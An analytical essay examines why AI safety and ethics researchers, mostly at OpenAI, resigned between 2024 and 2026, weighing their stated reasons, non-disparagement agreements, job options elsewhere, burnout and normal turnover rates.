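Resignations are a better test than dismissals or layoffs of whether treatment made people want to leave, because being dismissed or laid off is itself a form of treatment. The best-known cases involving ethics staff are Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from the company. OpenAI also fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. It accused him of leaking information, which he disputed.

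The eight people in the table all resigned. Seven of them worked at OpenAI, so the table is a poor guide to Google, Microsoft or Meta.

| Person and employer | Field | Left | Kind of resignation | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Safety | April 2024 | Protest | Company not ready for AGI |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Safety | October 2024 | Mixed reasons | Freedom to publish, independence, work largely done |
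| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Safety | Late 2024 | After a reorganisation | No place left for her work |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI | Ethics (economic effects) | September 2025 | Protest | Pressure to promote the company |
| Andrea Vallone, OpenAI | Mixed | End of 2025 | Unclear | None in public |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Mostly safety | February 2026 | Mixed reasons | Pressure on values, wish to do other work |
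| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Ethics | February 2026 | Protest | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | Safety | July 2026 | After a reorganisation | None in public |

None of the six who gave reasons for leaving mainly blamed headcount, pay or compute. Three of them, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Cunningham, complained about what they or their colleagues could publish. Former members of Google's ethics team had made a similar complaint about the approval process for research papers. Companies seem to have frustrated safety and ethics researchers in much the same way over publishing, so unequal treatment doesn't explain that frustration.

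### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on AI governance. He estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained in August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo said those who left had not coordinated their exits: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

Kokotajlo's estimate is probably about right, although he was a critic of the company and had left four months earlier. Goldman named eight people who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May. Those eight plus Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo make 11, so a total of 14 is plausible.

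Their motives are less certain. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to handle it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. But at least one of them, John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic, wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving.

Kokotajlo's complaint was mostly about influence. He told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" and that communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers could publish. He had considered leaving before the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman's return and the removal of three board members who cared about AGI safety convinced him to leave. Still, he said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

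Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he was leaving because the constraints on publishing had become too much for him, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told the company much of what he thought it needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

Fortune reported Brundage's first reason for leaving as a complaint that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research. Brundage's own account was milder. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them. He attributed part of the difficulty to OpenAI's prominence, because people examined its publications from many angles. He also encouraged others to work there, especially on safety.

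Brundage may have been tactful about why he left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and someone who has told his employer how to fix that might leave because nobody acted on the advice. OpenAI had also offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept. But he said OpenAI's leaders wouldn't find his view on readiness controversial, and he didn't accuse them of ignoring him.

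Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. In a farewell message she praised OpenAI for supporting "slightly weird" policy research, on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and whether AI could have feelings. With Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team closed, she no longer saw a place for that work. This is the clearest case of a reorganisation leading to a resignation. Brundage had said the team's members would move elsewhere, but transferred staff are more likely to keep their salaries than their research subjects.

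Campbell also wrote that the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture had unsettled her. If one resignation makes the next more likely, the 14 departures were not independent judgements on OpenAI, and a few early exits, for whatever reason, could have led to many of the others.

### Two ambiguous exits in 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. He told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, after a reorganisation that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research. Zeff reported the news for WIRED and quoted a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen said that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them faster, which had created bigger coordination problems for safety than ever before.

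One could read the change as a loss of authority for Heidecke's teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* noted critics' argument that a safety team inside a research division has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, but Heidecke did not publicly make that argument. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* suggested that OpenAI might be cutting safety procedures to release products faster, but acknowledged having no direct evidence. Heidecke may have left because he objected to the new structure, or because he had had enough after five years.

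Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since its launch in 2025, wrote much more about his reasons for leaving but was hardly more specific. In a letter to colleagues, reprinted in *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), he wrote that people often struggled to act on their values. He had noticed this in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He hoped to study poetry, and did not mention any decision he had opposed or resource he had lacked.

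In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore complained about the lack of detail in Sharma's letter and pointed out that public resignations are often advertisements for the person leaving or for their next company. Landymore more or less conceded that this doesn't fit Sharma very well, since he was planning a poetry degree. The letter is some evidence of strain at Anthropic, but not of unequal treatment. Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there. His final project was a study of how an assistant might distort its users' judgement, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Ethics staff often study the same subject, and Anthropic had evidently allowed a safety researcher to work on it.

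### Resignations over the effects on users

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

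OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements clearly, put them below the chatbot's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. Hitzig expected the first ones to follow these rules, but feared that advertising revenue would give the company strong incentives to break them later. She proposed, among other remedies, an independent board with binding power over how OpenAI used people's conversations for advertising. Her complaint was partly about authority, since she did not trust OpenAI to police itself.

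She also wrote that OpenAI seemed "to have stopped asking the questions I’d joined to help answer." That is close to a complaint about the status of her work, though she did not say that safety staff were treated better.

The economist Tom Cunningham complained more directly about his job. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), he told colleagues in a farewell message that tension was growing between rigorous analysis and informally promoting OpenAI. Landymore adds that Cunningham accused the company of discouraging research critical of AI's negative effects.

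Andrea Vallone's case is less clear. She founded OpenAI's "model policy" team, which worked on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. She did not respond to WIRED's request for comment for *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. The closest thing to an explanation is the anonymous claim that her mission had been "impossible".

The evidence that Vallone's team was treated poorly is mixed. In August 2025 OpenAI reorganised another team working on distressed users, moving most of its members under a different manager. But Vallone's team led a project that consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI said a model update then reduced undesirable responses in conversations with distressed users by 65% to 80%. Her team evidently had enough influence to help change a product used by hundreds of millions of people, even if its work was exhausting.

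### Reorganisations, personal risk and burnout

Ali and colleagues describe how ordinary working conditions can wear down ethics staff, who have to persuade product teams one person at a time. One interviewee found out who had the most influence on each team before presenting his results. Another had to ask engineers for help without asking too often.

Frequent reorganisations undid this work. When a company moves the one manager who listened to an ethics worker, the worker has to start again with someone else, whereas an engineer's code still runs after the engineer is moved. A doctoral student working as an intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects.

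Ethics staff also took personal risks by raising problems. An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company and later quit. He had realised that if a serious problem appeared around the time of a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to become a whistleblower. He had no protection, and he felt the company did not acknowledge the stress this caused. He said people in his position were often too junior to be deciding whether to stop a product.

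Dave is white, and several interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Ayesha, a woman of colour who had worked at several technology companies, often felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening. Some of the hostility she met reminded her of racist internet forums, but she still had to answer diplomatically. Ali and colleagues warn that exhaustion or retaliation could push such people out of a company.

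This is good evidence of how ethics work can lead to burnout, but not of how often it does. Dave is the only interviewee they describe as leaving because of the stress. The wider research that Deng and colleagues reviewed also links burnout to departures, but without giving a rate. No one seems to have compared burnout among ethics and safety staff. Safety staff may find it just as stressful to warn of a catastrophe while their employer speeds up its releases.

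### Where could they go?

Safety staff could often do the same work for a competitor. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and said he would "continue the superalignment mission" there. Fortune also suggested that growing distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic recruit researchers. OpenAI recruited from Anthropic too, hiring Dylan Scandinaro to run its Preparedness team.

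Some safety leaders joined or founded new companies. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, helped found Thinking Machines Lab. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also need people who can test advanced models. Brundage planned to work for a non-profit, partly because he wanted to be independent of industry.

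Ethics staff had fewer places to do the same work for similar pay. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left Google for Gebru's research institute, and one of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed moved to a non-profit. Hitzig was a junior fellow at Harvard when her essay appeared. These jobs offer more freedom to criticise companies, but usually less money and no access to unreleased models.

The boundary has become less strict, at least for people with technical skills. Hitzig later joined the Anthropic Institute, and Chloé Bakalar had moved from Meta to OpenAI. Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Vallone had joined Leike's alignment team, where she planned to keep studying how to shape a model's behaviour in new situations. Someone who specialised in chatbots' effects on users could therefore take the same route as a safety researcher.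 An ethicist who specialised in privacy law or fieldwork would probably have found that move harder.

Outside job options affect researchers' bargaining power before anyone leaves. Suppose two researchers each earn $425,000 and threaten to quit unless their company delays a launch. The first has an offer from a rival at the same salary, while the second's best alternative is a non-profit job that pays $150,000. Quitting would cost the second researcher $275,000 a year and the first nothing, so their manager has more reason to believe the first researcher's threat. The company would also lose more if the first researcher left, because a competitor would gain her expertise.

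The Superalignment team's members were highly employable, but the team still did not get its compute. Executives may be willing to lose a researcher if meeting her demands would slow down their main product.

Easy exits can also weaken the people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the option of leaving makes complaints more forceful but can also draw away the people most likely to complain. This may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion shapes which views count as reasonable inside a company, and each safety researcher who left made the remaining ones a smaller minority.

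### Who could afford to speak?

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI required people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, meaning those they had already earned. For many of them, these shares made up most of what OpenAI had paid them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the terms to Kelsey Piper of Vox. OpenAI dropped them soon after her report made them public. Kokotajlo said the shares he was risking were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would take such a risk, and those with children, debts or no other job offer would find it especially hard. The people who protested therefore did not necessarily have the strongest grievances.

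The agreements also make the earlier record hard to interpret, because someone who left OpenAI quietly in 2022 may have been content or may have signed one. Google, Microsoft and Meta had less of this kind of leverage, since their employees can sell vested shares on the stock market. But ordinary non-disclosure agreements still limited what those employees could say about their work.

We can't infer much from silence after May 2024 either. Vallone and Heidecke may have had complaints they preferred not to publish, perhaps because they expected to work with the same people again. Anyone who leaves over a clear dispute, by contrast, is likely to get attention. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* presented several exits in early 2026 as a warning sign, but noted that the people leaving had not always given ethics as their only reason.

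### Would they have left anyway?

Layoffs across the technology industry explain when many ethics staff lost their jobs, but they don't fully explain why ethics teams lost so many people. Twitter laid off about half its employees but 17 of the 18 people on its ethics team. If each employee had a 50% chance of being laid off, a team of 18 would lose at least 17 people about once in 14,000 cases (19 ÷ 2¹⁸). Companies don't choose whom to lay off at random, and Twitter may have cut some other teams just as heavily, but its new management evidently thought it could do without the ethics team.

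Resignations should be compared with normal turnover at AI companies, which is high. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) described three top executives leaving Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026, all of whom OpenAI quickly hired. OpenAI lost its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and the technology chief of its enterprise business on a single day that April, according to The Next Web. Axios described the departures of OpenAI's safety leaders as part of a wider turnover of executives before the company went public. An individual exit such as Heidecke's is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to safety.

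Kokotajlo's estimate for 2024 is stronger evidence because it covers a whole group. He estimated that 14 of 30 safety staff left in the first eight months of the year. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 provide a rough benchmark. A journalist counted 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, possibly counting some people twice, and found that five were still there in October 2024. That is a loss of roughly 30% each year. At that rate, about six of the 30 safety staff would have left in those eight months.

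The benchmark may even be too high, because several of those authors left together to found Anthropic. So OpenAI's safety staff probably left unusually fast that year. The closure of Superalignment is an obvious possible cause, but so are better offers from Anthropic and friends leaving, and some people probably left for all three reasons.

No one can calculate a resignation rate for ethics staff at OpenAI, because there were so few, or for safety or ethics staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta. Those three companies would have to publish each group's size at the start of a year and the number who resigned during it, excluding layoffs and transfers. Even then, a higher rate among safety staff could mean that they were unhappier, or only that more rivals wanted to hire them.
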